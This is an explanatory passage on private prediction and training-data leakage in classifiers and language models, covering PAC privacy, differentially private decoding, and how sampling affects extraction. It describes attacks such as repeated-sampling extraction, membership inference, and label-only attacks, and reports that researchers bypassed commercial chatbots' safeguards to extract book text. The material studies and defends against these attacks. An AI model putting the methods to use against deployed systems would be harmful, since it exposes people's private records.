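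The people described in the queries also need protection, because later answers depend on their symptoms. Naor and colleagues' guarantee covers both them and the people in the training records, even if an attacker chooses the queries. But accuracy depends on the queries coming from the same population as the training records, so a rival could spoil later answers by sending strange cases. The hospital could avoid this by collecting fresh unlabelled cases itself.

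So far this is mainly a theoretical result. *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* gives the size of the starting dataset as about d²/(αε²) records. With d = 10, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that is around 200,000 records, twenty times as many as the hospital has. The relabelling step can also take an impractical amount of computing, although it is fast for simple rules such as cutoffs.

Naor and colleagues add that a hidden model may memorize parts of its training data without directly threatening anyone's privacy. Such memorization helps with tasks like those of Brown and colleagues, but not when a patient's correct diagnosis depends on a single earlier record.

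### Noise that depends on the query

*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) attributes the poor results to differential privacy's worst-case noise, not to private prediction itself. The paper instead uses PAC privacy, which adds less noise to answers that would be the same whichever records the model had trained on.

The hospital would draw 128 random halves of its records, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and train a model on each half. It would then secretly pick one of the 128 models to give all the answers. For each query, it would run every model and add noise to the chosen model's answer based on how much the 128 answers differ. If all 128 models predict pneumonia, the hospital would not need to add any noise.

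The privacy budget limits the *mutual information* between the answers and the secret choice, which is how much the answers reveal on average about which half the hospital picked. After each answer, the system calculates what a perfectly informed attacker could have worked out and adjusts the noise in the next answer to match. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with this adjustment, the total leakage is the sum of the leakage from each answer, even if the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers.

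They tested a budget of 2⁻³² per answer. After a million answers, no attacker could guess correctly more than 51.08% of the time whether a given record was in the chosen half. The table compares the accuracy with the best DP-SGD results they cite.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, all records | 97.37% | 84.02% |
| Ordinary model, random half | 95.80% | 77.79% |
| PAC-private answers | 87.79% | 56.11% |
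| DP-SGD | 72.32% (ε = 1) | 43.33% (ε = 3) |

In the same experiments, the accuracy of differentially private voting fell to that of random guessing as the number of answers grew, even with the best number of voting models and tighter privacy accounting than van der Maaten and Hannun used. PAC-private accuracy hardly changed when the budget per answer fell from 2⁻¹⁶ to 2⁻³², because queries on which all the models agree need no noise at any budget, and the noise on the others was already overwhelming. The average accuracy therefore obscures a sharp difference between easy queries, which get the right answer, and disputed ones, which get a nearly random choice among the labels the models disagree about.

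The privacy budget still runs out eventually, so Zhu and colleagues also trained a student model. They collected 210,000 private labels for public images, kept the roughly 84,000 they were most confident about, and reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. DP-SGD with access to similar public images reached 94.7% at ε = 1, so when both methods can use public data, much of the advantage over private training disappears. The student has a much stricter limit on membership inference, 50.49% compared with 73.11% for DP-SGD.

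Those percentages measure slightly different protections. Differential privacy holds even against someone who knows every record except Jane's. PAC privacy relies on the attacker not knowing which half the hospital picked, and someone who knew the 128 halves and a few of the records in the chosen one could soon work out the rest. It gives Jane a strong promise that nobody can tell whether her record was in the chosen half. But because it assumes the attacker already knows the full collection of records, it doesn't promise that the answers will hide that she was a patient at the hospital.

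## Can a language model's text be made private token by token?

A classifier gives one answer per query, but a language model chooses every token in its reply. If the hospital's chatbot writes a 300-token letter, it makes 300 choices, and each can reveal something about its training records. In the earlier voting example, spreading an ε of 1 over 100 answers made a 95-to-5 vote come out wrong 29% of the time. At that rate, a 100-token reply would contain about 29 wrong tokens.

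Each token becomes part of the input for the next. This causes no extra privacy loss, because the user has already seen the token and the composition rules allow queries that depend on earlier answers. But it makes the writing worse, because one absurd word can spoil everything after it.

Text has an advantage, though, because a language model already picks each token at random. A system can therefore protect the records by changing the token probabilities, without adding separate noise.

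### Mixing in a harmless prediction

Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models*, proposed the simplest version, DP-decoding. It replaces the model's probabilities q with

q′ = λq + (1 − λ)u,

where u gives every token the same probability and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model fine-tuned on patients' notes has to continue the phrase "Jane Smith takes", and its whole vocabulary is aspirin, insulin and lithium. The model has memorized Jane's note, so it gives them probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%. With λ = 1/2, the mixture gives 19%, 19% and 62%.

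For T tokens and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, the privacy loss is

ε = T · ln[(1 + (|V| − 1)λ) / (1 − λ)].

In the example this is ln 4, or about 1.4. But with a realistic vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the same λ gives about 11.9 for every token, because an equal share of the probability is so small that a memorized word can still be far more likely than the others. Half of the output would also be words drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary.

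Majmudar and colleagues tested the method on a model that fills in missing words. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better. At an ε of 60 or below, perplexity was more than 40% higher than without protection, and at 50 or below the model was unusable. By the formula, those values of ε cover only about five missing tokens per example. An ε of 60 lets someone's odds change by a factor of about 10²⁶, yet the researchers conclude that reasonable guarantees are possible with little loss of performance.

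A public language model, which has never trained on the hospital's records, is a better thing to mix in than random words. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, built a system called PMixED on this idea. It splits the private records into N parts and fine-tunes a copy of the public model on each. For every token, it moves each copy's prediction p_i towards the public prediction p₀:

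p̄_i = λ_i p_i + (1 − λ_i) p₀.

It chooses the largest λ_i that keeps the mixture within a set distance of p₀. The distance is the Rényi divergence,

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ_x P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α),

measured in both directions. PMixED then averages the mixtures and picks a token.

Suppose the public model gives aspirin, insulin and lithium probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With α = 2 and a maximum distance of 0.1, the copy that memorized Jane's note gets a λ of about 0.19, and its mixture is 42%, 25% and 33%. If three other copies give the same probabilities as the public model, the average probability of lithium is 23%. Without Jane's record it would be 20%, so seeing the word "lithium" reveals little about her.

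PMixED fixes the number of tokens in advance and divides its budget equally among them, so a longer text requires a smaller distance. If the limit in the example were 100 times smaller, λ would fall to about 0.02 and that copy's probability for lithium would fall to 21%.

In the main experiment, Flemings and colleagues used GPT-2 and split the private data into 80 parts, with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. On Wikipedia text, perplexity was 38.6 for the public model, 32.0 for PMixED and 25.1 for an ordinary fine-tuned model, so PMixED kept about half of the improvement from the private data. It did about one point better than DP-SGD, even though its guarantee covers a whole part of the data, while DP-SGD's covered single records. With ε between 2 and 4, however, PMixED did little better than the public model.

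That budget covered 1,024 tokens, very roughly 750 words, across all users. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens worsened perplexity by only 1.6 points, but a busy chatbot could write that many tokens in minutes.

An earlier system, SubMix, uses its privacy budget more flexibly. In *Submix*, Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) trained two models on each part of the data, using different people's records for each model. If the two models' predictions for the next token agree, neither model is likely to be repeating something it memorized, so SubMix relies on them heavily. If one has memorized Jane's note, the other's prediction will probably differ, and SubMix relies more on the public model. It deducts from each part's budget according to how much removing that part would have changed the answer. Once any part's budget runs out, SubMix uses only the public model.

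For 1,024 tokens of Wikipedia text, SubMix reached a perplexity of 26.9, compared with 37.5 for the public model and 20.0 for the ordinary fine-tuned model. Ginart and colleagues report an ε of 2, measured as a Rényi divergence. By their conversion formula, that is about 13.5 in the usual units with δ = 10⁻⁵. The guarantee is also looser than ordinary differential privacy, because when SubMix stops using the private models depends on the records and can reveal something about them.

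They also tested whether SubMix would reveal secret codes of two to five digits. An ordinary fine-tuned model produced a real code in at least 90% of attempts. SubMix stopped this attack even with ε = 100, which guarantees almost no privacy, but the attack was simple and a better one might have succeeded.

*Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) adds similar accounting to PMixED. It also uses the public model alone for any token where the private predictions differ too much from the public one. This saves privacy budget, but the hospital's records would often have been most useful for those tokens.

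### Noise only where the models disagree

In September 2026, *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* adapted Zhu and colleagues' classifier method to text. Its guarantee, PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy, comes from Xiao and Devadas's *PAC Privacy* (2022) and concerns how hard it is to work out a secret from what a system releases.

The definition assumes that the secret S comes from a known probability distribution. An attacker who knows this distribution and how the system works sees the output Y and guesses something about S. The system is PAC private if no such attacker can succeed more often than a stated limit. If the best guess without the output is right with probability p₀, and p₁ is the probability with it, then

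p₁ − p₀ ≤ √(I(S; Y)/2),

where I(S; Y) is the mutual information between the secret and the output.

As in the classifier version, the secret is which of 128 overlapping training sets the system uses, and each record is in 64 of them. The researchers took 2,048 Wikipedia articles from the standard dataset WikiText-103 and added 16 artificial records. They trained an adapter on each set instead of a full model, using GPT-2-small, a public model with 124 million weights, as the base. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, here about 600,000, that changes the base model's output without changing its original weights.

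One secretly chosen adapter again gives all the answers. Each token takes three steps:

1. The public model lists its 200 most likely next tokens.
2. Every adapter votes for one token on the list.
3. If all 128 agree, the system outputs that token without noise. Otherwise, it gives the secret adapter's choice a score of 1 and the other tokens that received votes a score of 0. It adds random noise to the scores and outputs the token with the highest result.

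As before, the noise depends on how much the votes vary and on what earlier answers could have revealed. If two tokens have shares π and 1 − π of the vote at the start, the noise in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

√(2π(1 − π)/b),

where b is the privacy budget for one token. After T tokens, the mutual information is at most bT. With b = 2⁻³² and a million tokens, this is 0.00023, which gives the same 51.08% limit on membership inference as in the classifier experiment.

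GPT-2 repeats itself when it always chooses the most likely token, so the researchers also had the adapters vote by sampling. The adapters all used the same random numbers, because with separate ones even identical adapters would often disagree, and the system would add noise unnecessarily. In 256-token texts, sampling this way reduced repetition to about the level of human writing.

The table shows how often each system predicted the next token of new articles correctly.

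| System | Likeliest token | Sampled token |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 38.2% | 25.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all articles | 43.9% | 31.5% |
| Adapters without noise | 42.8% | 30.7% |
| Adapters with b = 2⁻³² | 42.4% | 30.6% |
| Share of fine-tuning gain kept | 74% | 84% |

When each adapter voted for its likeliest token, all 128 agreed at 83.4% of positions, so those positions needed no noise. At the other positions, the noise was so strong that the system chose almost evenly among the tokens with any votes. This did little harm because the disputed votes weren't very informative. At 70% of the disputed positions in the sampling test, no adapter voted for the correct token. At the rest, the majority was right only 52% of the time.

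The adapters may have agreed so often because they had learned little from the private articles. Fine-tuning on all of them improved accuracy by only six points. With a larger model that memorized more of its records, the adapters might disagree more often and therefore need more noise. The experiment used one small model, one dataset and one way of dividing it, so the results may not carry over to current chatbots. Running all 128 adapters also took five times as long per token as running one model.

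PAC privacy is a weaker guarantee than differential privacy, as the researchers acknowledge. It assumes a known random procedure selected the training set, while differential privacy covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record. PAC privacy also limits leakage only on average, so a system could reveal its secret choice once in 21,000 runs, and nothing the rest of the time, and still stay within the same limit of 0.00023. Zhu and colleagues note that differential privacy with ε = 0.04 and δ = 10⁻⁵ also limits membership inference to about 51%, but matching that one limit doesn't make the two guarantees equivalent.

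The researchers also compared their system with PMixED, capping the success rate of membership inference at 73.11% for both (an ε of about 1). Their system kept 98% of its adapters' noise-free accuracy gain, whether it wrote 100 tokens or a million. PMixED kept at most 56% of its own gain at 100 tokens and 3% at a million, when it answered 85% of queries with the public model alone. These figures use the more generous of two ways to count PMixED's privacy budget.

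The comparison isn't entirely fair to PMixED, because matching the two systems on membership inference doesn't account for PMixED's stronger guarantee. PMixED also benefits from having many parts, but the dataset was so small that the researchers tried no more than 32, compared with the original 80. A larger dataset could narrow the gap, but PMixED would still get worse over longer texts because its fixed budget would have to cover more tokens.

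### Hidden membership, visible text

The 16 artificial records were canaries, texts planted in the training data to test whether a system reveals them. No adapter voted for a canary's secret token, even when its training data repeated the canary up to 64 times. The researchers therefore simulated perfect memorization. Where the secret token would come next, they made the 64 adapters trained on the canary vote for that token, without changing any weights. For each of two canaries and each noise level, they ran 2,000 trials. In each trial, the system picked a new secret adapter and wrote one token.

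Suppose the canary is a record that Jane Smith takes lithium. The 64 adapters trained on it vote for "lithium", and the other 64 vote for "aspirin". Without noise, the output is the secret adapter's vote, so an output of "lithium" shows that Jane's record was in the secret training set.

With noise, the secret vote still puts lithium's score one point above or below aspirin's. But for an even split, the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 1/√(2b), which grows well beyond one point as b shrinks. The table shows the increase this calculation predicts in how often the canary token appears when the record is in the secret set, alongside the increase observed.

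| Budget per token | Standard deviation of noise | Calculated gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 100 points | 100 points |
| 2⁻⁴ | 2.8 | 28 points | 26 to 28 points |
| 2⁻⁸ | 11 | 7 points | 6 to 12 points |
| 2⁻¹⁶ | 181 | 0.4 points | −2 to 1 points |

Each measured gap has a margin of error of about four points, so at b = 2⁻¹⁶ the attack did no better than guessing. Yet the canary token still appeared 49% to 51% of the time when the record was in the secret set and about 51% of the time when it wasn't. More noise wouldn't help, because it would make the choice between "lithium" and "aspirin" more even but leave "lithium" as one of the two options.

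The guarantee hides which half of the records the system is using. Whichever half that is, 64 of the adapters have trained on Jane's record and can output "lithium". The guarantee also assumes that the attacker already knows what every record says, so printing Jane's prescription doesn't count as a leak. Her employer, who doesn't know what she is prescribed, could learn a lot from it. This system writes "lithium" after her name half the time, while a model that had never trained on her record might hardly ever write it there.

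Withholding the contents requires a different comparison, between a system that has Jane's record and one that never had it. Differential privacy makes this comparison, which is why Jane's record could raise the probability of "lithium" only from 20% to 23% in the PMixED example. But if the public model had already learned her prescription, PMixED could still print it.

The experiment covered only one token at a time. If the same even split applied to every token of a longer secret, the model would output a complete ten-token secret about once in 1,000 attempts. But an attacker who already had the first nine tokens would get the last one half the time.

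Canaries made of unusual tokens never appeared, because their secret tokens weren't among the public model's 200 candidates. Limiting the output to those candidates can block a strange string of characters but not the name of a common drug.

### Documents in the prompt

A hospital may not need to train a model on its notes. It can put them in the prompt of a public model and ask for a new text based on them. The records to protect are then in the prompt.

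Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, protect each document in a batch of B documents. For every token, their system runs the model once with each document and once with none. It then combines the resulting logits as

φ̄ = φ_pub + (1/B) Σ_i clip_C(φ_i − φ_pub),

where φ_i are the logits with document i, φ_pub are the logits with no document, and clip_C limits each difference to between −C and C. One document can therefore change any combined logit by at most C/B. Choosing a token at random from these logits is the exponential mechanism again, with the logits as scores.

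An earlier method limited the logits themselves, so it used up privacy budget on grammar and general knowledge that the public model already had. The differences from the public model's logits are much smaller. For medical notes, a limit of about 1 left more than 95% of these differences unchanged, while the earlier method needed a limit of about 8.

With C = 1, a temperature of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a 500-token text has an ε of about 17 if it draws on eight documents and 3.6 if it draws on 32, which requires 33 model runs per token. Vinod and colleagues report good results on medical, legal and commercial text with at most four to eight times the computing of ordinary generation, about an eighth of what earlier methods needed. Their system also avoids very unlikely tokens by sampling from a slightly enlarged list of the public model's most probable tokens. SubMix and PMixED have to sample from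 the full range of tokens, because restricting it could leak more.

Since no document can have much influence, the output mostly reflects what the documents have in common. InvisibleInk could write realistic artificial patient notes, but it couldn't summarize Jane's. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (Bhusal, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to write artificial examples for later prompts. Reusing those examples causes no further privacy loss, so the privacy budget limits how many examples the system can write but not how many questions it can answer with them.

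*DP-FUSION* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for rewriting a single document. A person or a program first marks the sensitive words and sorts them into groups, such as names and dates. For each token, the model runs once without any sensitive words and once for each group, with only that group restored. The system uses PMixED's rule to move each group's prediction towards the one made without sensitive words, then averages the results and picks a token. With eight groups, this takes nine runs per token, which can happen at the same time.

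The researchers tested DP-Fusion on European human rights cases. An attacker saw the rewritten text and everything in the original except one group of words, and had to pick the missing words from five options. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Perplexity here measures how well each method predicted the original document.

| Method | Perplexity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the full document | 1.03 | 63% |
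| Rewriting with sensitive words removed | 1.46 | 28% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 1.46 | 26% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 1.43 | 29% |
| DP-decoding, λ = 0.1 | 14.15 | 16% |
| DP-decoding, λ = 0.9 | 3.96 | 66% |

DP-Fusion did far better than DP-decoding, but only slightly better than removing the sensitive words. When a language model compared the rewritten texts, it rated DP-Fusion's loosest setting better than plain removal only 56% of the time. Thareja and colleagues found a larger advantage on medical text with more sensitive words. DP-Fusion also adds a formal guarantee, but the guarantee is weak, with an ε between 16 and 66.

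The guarantee also covers only the marked words. A standard program for finding the words to mark missed 3.9% of them in the court cases. Even if the program marked every name and date, the description of a rare illness would stay in the text and could be enough to identify the patient.

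## Do ordinary sampling and informal noise hide training data?

The systems in the previous section alter a model's token probabilities and track how much each token reveals. Most chatbots do neither, but they do pick each token at random, using a formula with the same form as the exponential mechanism from differential privacy. This similarity raises the question of whether ordinary sampling protects the training data with no extra work.

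A language model picks a token with logit z with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. Let Δ be the most that one record can change any logit. With the logits as scores, this is the exponential mechanism with

ε = 2Δ/T.

*Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) proves the same limit directly. Changing one record can multiply e^(z/T) by at most e^(Δ/T), and it can shrink the denominator by at most the same factor. The probability of any token therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/T), and the privacy losses for a reply of L tokens add up to at most 2ΔL/T.

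Suppose one record can change a logit by up to 10, and the temperature is 1. Each token then has an ε of 20, so a single token could change someone's odds that the record was in the training data by a factor of up to about 485 million. Over 100 tokens, ε is 2,000, which is too large to give a useful privacy guarantee. Even with the tighter composition rule, bringing the total down to 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵ requires an ε of about 0.02 per token, and therefore a temperature of about 1,000. At that temperature, a token whose logit is 20 points higher than another's is only 2% more likely, so the chatbot would write random words.

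These are upper limits, and the real leakage could be much smaller. But it can't be small for a record the model has memorized. Suppose a model trained without Jane's note writes "lithium" after her name once in 10,000 attempts, and a model trained on the note writes it 90% of the time. The ratio is 9,000, so ε is at least 9.1 for that one word.

### Which data does the limit cover?

The value of Δ depends on which data can change. Yang and Zhu's limit applies when the database that an AI system consults while answering can change but the model stays the same. A similar limit for training data would require knowing the most that adding Jane's note to the training set could move any logit, for any prompt, and ordinary training does not limit that movement.

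Even for documents in the prompt, the system has to limit how much each one can change the logits. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Aware Decoding* that a single retrieved document can otherwise change them by any amount. Their system treats the logits for each token as a vector and scales it down if its length exceeds C. Changing a document can then move the vector by at most 2C, and the system adds noise to the result.

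However, the amount of noise depends on the logits, which depend on the private documents. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the ε they report describes the noise the system happened to use and is not a worst-case limit. The system also adds the least noise where the model is most confident, which is risky because a model copying a patient's note word for word may be very confident. Wang and colleagues report that the system still substantially reduced leaks in tests on medical conversations and emails.

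In *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022) used temperature to hide who wrote a text. They trained GPT-2 to paraphrase reviews, keeping the content but removing the author's style. The privacy guarantee covers the review given to the model as input, not the text the model was trained on. To keep Δ finite, they restricted every logit to between 0 and 1.

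A test of the paraphrasing method used film reviews by ten prolific users. A classifier trained to identify the reviewers scored 0.98 on the original reviews, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, and only about 0.2 on the paraphrases. But when the attacker trained the classifier on paraphrased reviews, it scored between 0.62 and 0.66. For an older method that adds noise to each word separately, training on protected reviews raised the score from 0.28 to 0.90 at ε = 10. A defence can therefore look strong only because the attacker hasn't trained the classifier on protected text.

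Temperature had little effect on the result. It differed by a factor of 200 between the strictest and loosest settings, but the better attacker's score moved only from 0.62 to 0.66. The strictest setting is also hard to reconcile with the formula. With logits between 0 and 1 and a temperature of 20, each token can be at most about 5% more likely than any other, so the output should be gibberish. Yet the paraphrases had a lower perplexity than the original reviews, meaning they were more predictable to a language model. The formal guarantee probably doesn't apply to the text in that experiment.

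### Trying more than once

The formula gives no guarantee about training data, so how well ordinary sampling hides it has to be measured. The usual test is to give a model the beginning of a training text and check whether it continues the text word for word, as Google did with VaultGemma. Most such tests make one attempt with *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most likely token. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2022 that random sampling is a poor way to extract training data because it makes text more varied and so less likely to match an existing document. This is reasonable for a single attempt, but an attacker can make many attempts.

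Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore count attempts. They call a passage *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if a model that receives its beginning will produce the exact continuation at least once in n attempts, with probability at least p. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The attacker therefore needs

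n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q).

Someone with access to the model's probabilities can find q without making the attempts, by running the model once on the true text and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens.

In one example, researchers prompted Pythia 12B, an open model, to continue a training text for 50 tokens. Greedy decoding got the first 36 right, but the correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so it chose another one and never returned to the original text. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at a temperature of 1 reproduced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, because every later token was the most likely one once the 37th was right. An attacker would need about six attempts on average, and 14 for a 90% chance of success.

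If a passage has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each attempt, an attacker needs 2,302 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. A program can send that many queries unless the service limits them. The attacker may not know which of the 2,302 answers is genuine, but Hayes and colleagues note that many secrets, such as phone and credit card numbers, are easy to check elsewhere.

They compared the two kinds of decoding on 10,000 passages from Enron's emails, which were in the Pythia models' training data. The table shows the share of passages that each model reproduced exactly.

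| Decoding | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.3% | 3.07% |
| Sampling, with as many attempts as needed | 9.04% | 16.07% |

Over many attempts, random sampling exposed five to seven times as many passages as greedy decoding. The list of 40 tokens limits how many passages can be exposed, because sampling can never produce a passage that contains a token outside the list.

Sampling does help against an attacker who makes only a few attempts. Greedy decoding extracted a certain number of passages from Pythia 2.8B. With sampling, attackers needed more than 17 attempts per passage before that many passages each had a 50% chance of appearing, and more than 169 for a 99.9% chance. If a service allows fewer than ten attempts, almost no passages are certain to leak. But this protection depends as much on the limit as on the randomness, and an attacker with several accounts could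 get around the limit.

With so many attempts, a model might produce a passage by luck, so Hayes and colleagues checked 10,000 emails that the model had never seen. Within 500,000 attempts each, 0.3% of the unseen emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training passages, which means luck explains little of the result.

The choice of test can also change which model looks safer. Greedy decoding extracted more training data from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same collection of text, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of attempts.

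A higher temperature makes extraction slower. Suppose a model has memorized a 50-token passage so well that each correct token has a 99% probability, and a single rival token has the other 1%. At a temperature of 1, the model reproduces the passage 60.5% of the time. Doubling the temperature lowers the probability of each correct token to about 91% and that of the whole passage to 0.8%, so an attacker needs 276 attempts instead of three for a 90% chance of extracting it. Real vocabularies have more rival tokens, which would slow the attack further, but a higher temperature also makes ordinary answers worse. Attackers can also lower the temperature themselves on the many services that let users choose it.

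The number of sampling rounds also matters in *diffusion language models*, which start with blanks and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that using more rounds makes an exact copy of training text more likely, provided the blanks are filled in a fixed order and extra correct context never makes the right token less likely. In one example, a model reproduced someone's contact details when it filled in the blanks gradually but not when it filled them all at once. The paper also found that these models leaked less personal information than ordinary language models under matching conditions.

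### Almost the same words

A test that counts only exact copies misses a chatbot's output if it reproduces Jane's note but changes "takes" to "is taking", though her employer learns just as much. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of continuations that differ from the original by only a few tokens.

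There are too many such continuations to check them all, so the method searches for the most probable ones, and its total is a lower limit on the true risk. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the exact text had a probability of 14.3%, but three nearly identical versions together had 35.8%. Some passages with no chance of appearing exactly had more than an 85% chance of appearing with small changes. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model, counting versions with small changes raised the share of Wikipedia passages considered extractable from 1.42% to 2.57%.

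Much of the variety that sampling adds to memorized text may therefore be trivial. The formal guarantee of differential privacy is more robust here because it limits the probability of every set of outputs, including the set of all rewordings of Jane's note.

### Whole books

Averages over short passages can hide how much a model has stored about one document. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured 200 books in 14 models whose weights are public. They counted a 50-token passage as extracted if the model's probability of producing it was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because reaching it takes an average probability of about 87% per correct token. At 80% per token, a model would reproduce the passage only about once in 70,000 attempts.

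Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and decoded without any randomness, it produced nearly the entire text. An attacker can decode this way when they have the weights and can choose the decoding method.

Commercial chatbots give outsiders less control, and their developers add safeguards against copying. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. The table shows how much of the first *Harry Potter* book each one reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches.

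| Model | Share of the book |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers had bypassed their safeguards. The settings also differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them fairly. Most of the experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. Newer models have replaced all four, and these figures don't show how much their successors would reveal.

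The results show that a commercial chatbot's sampling and safeguards don't always hide what it has memorized. They are weaker evidence about Jane's note. Passages from a famous book probably occur many times in the training data, in copies, quotations and reviews, and Hayes and colleagues found that phone numbers were easier to extract the more often they were repeated. A note that occurs once is much less likely to be extracted, mainly because the model probably hasn't memorized it. An attacker would also need to know how the note begins.

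### Noise on confidence values

A classifier's owner can take a similar shortcut by adding noise to the confidence values without proving anything about it. The best-known example is MemGuard, which Jia and colleagues published in 2019 in response to attacks like that of Shokri and colleagues. MemGuard makes a small change to the values, chosen to mislead the attacker's classifier. The change never affects which label comes first, so the model stays exactly as accurate. Repeated queries get the same noise, so an attacker can't average it away. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the attacks' accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing.

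Attackers got around this by ignoring the confidence values. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to a record, such as shifting or rotating an image, and checked whether the model's predicted label changed. The label tends to stay the same through more of these changes if the record was in the training data, because training moves the model's decision boundaries away from that data. MemGuard doesn't change any predicted labels, so it has no effect on this attack.

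The label-only attacks did about as well as attacks that used the confidence values. Only differentially private training and strong penalties on large weights stopped all the attacks, and both reduce how much the model depends on individual records. MemGuard left that dependence in place and only masked its effect on the confidence values.

Researchers still propose adding noise to outputs. In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied models that check chatbot conversations for harmful requests or signs of distress. Companies may train these models on real conversations about self-harm or mental illness, so even the fact that someone's conversation was in the training data can be very sensitive.

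Their attack concentrates on conversations that are hard to classify. To find these, they trained a separate classifier on other data and picked the conversations for which it gave the correct label the lowest probability. They then compared the target model's confidence in the correct label with that of another model that had never trained on those conversations. If only the target is confident, it has probably memorized the answer. Against a classifier that detects users needing emotional support, the attack found 19% of the flagged conversations in the training data at a 5% false-alarm rate, 3.5 times as many as without the focus on hard cases.

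As a defence, Hughes and colleagues added Laplace noise to the logits before turning them into probabilities. They scored the attack on how well it ranks training conversations above others, with 0.5 being the score for guessing. Noise of scale up to 0.1 reduced this score by 0.02 to 0.05 and lowered the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. At a scale of 0.5, the score for their smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, fell from 0.87 to 0.70. They call the noise an effective defence, although 0.70 is well above guessing.

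Adding noise to the logits would probably be less effective against an attacker who sends each conversation several times. With two possible labels, the two probabilities reveal the difference between the noisy logits. Averaging that difference over 25 answers makes the noise five times smaller, so noise with a scale of 0.5 hides no more than noise with a scale of 0.1 does in a single answer. Fixing the noise for each conversation would not stop an attacker who rewords it, as with Diffix. An attacker could also use only the labels, which small amounts of noise rarely change.

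The noise has no meaningful ε either, because nothing limits how far one conversation can move a logit. Even if a conversation could move a logit by at most 1, noise with a scale of 0.1 would give an ε of 10 for that logit alone in a single answer.

Another of their experiments changed the training data instead. When a company has few examples of users in distress, it may repeat them to balance the data. Training on two copies of each document raised the attack's score on hard cases by 0.11, and four copies raised it by 0.14. Replacing the copies with paraphrases lowered the score by 0.08 to 0.10 compared with no repetition, and the classifier was more accurate than one trained without the extra examples. Paraphrasing gives no guarantee, but it leaves less for an attacker to find, however many times the attacker queries the model.

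### Noise on the question

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, add noise to the query instead of the answer. Their system makes many copies of the query, adds different random noise to each and returns the label that the model gives most often. This technique, called randomized smoothing, was developed to stop small changes to an input from fooling a classifier. It guarantees that the label stays the same for all queries within a distance of

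R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 1 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is about 1.28.

Someone who sees only the label can't tell which of two queries within this distance produced it. The system has to estimate p_A and p_B from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance α of failing. If α is 1%, the observer guesses the right query at most 50.5% of the time.

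This protects the patient described in the query, whereas differential privacy protects the patients in the training data. Jin and colleagues tested it with 100,000 health insurance records and a model that labelled people as high-risk or not. The attacker saw that someone was high-risk and knew everything about the person except their age. Without protection, the attacker could use the label to narrow the age to a range of 23.5 years in the median case. With σ = 1 and 5,000 noisy copies per query, the range grew only to about 30 years, while the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 84%.

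Robust Privacy did better against *model inversion*, in which an attacker repeatedly adjusts an artificial input until the model firmly assigns it to a chosen class. The target model recognized the faces of 1,000 people, so a successful attack produced a likeness of a particular person. The attacker saw only labels, and the method used 100 noisy copies per query.

| Defence | Accuracy | Attack success |
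|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Randomized response on the label | 95.4% | 71% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
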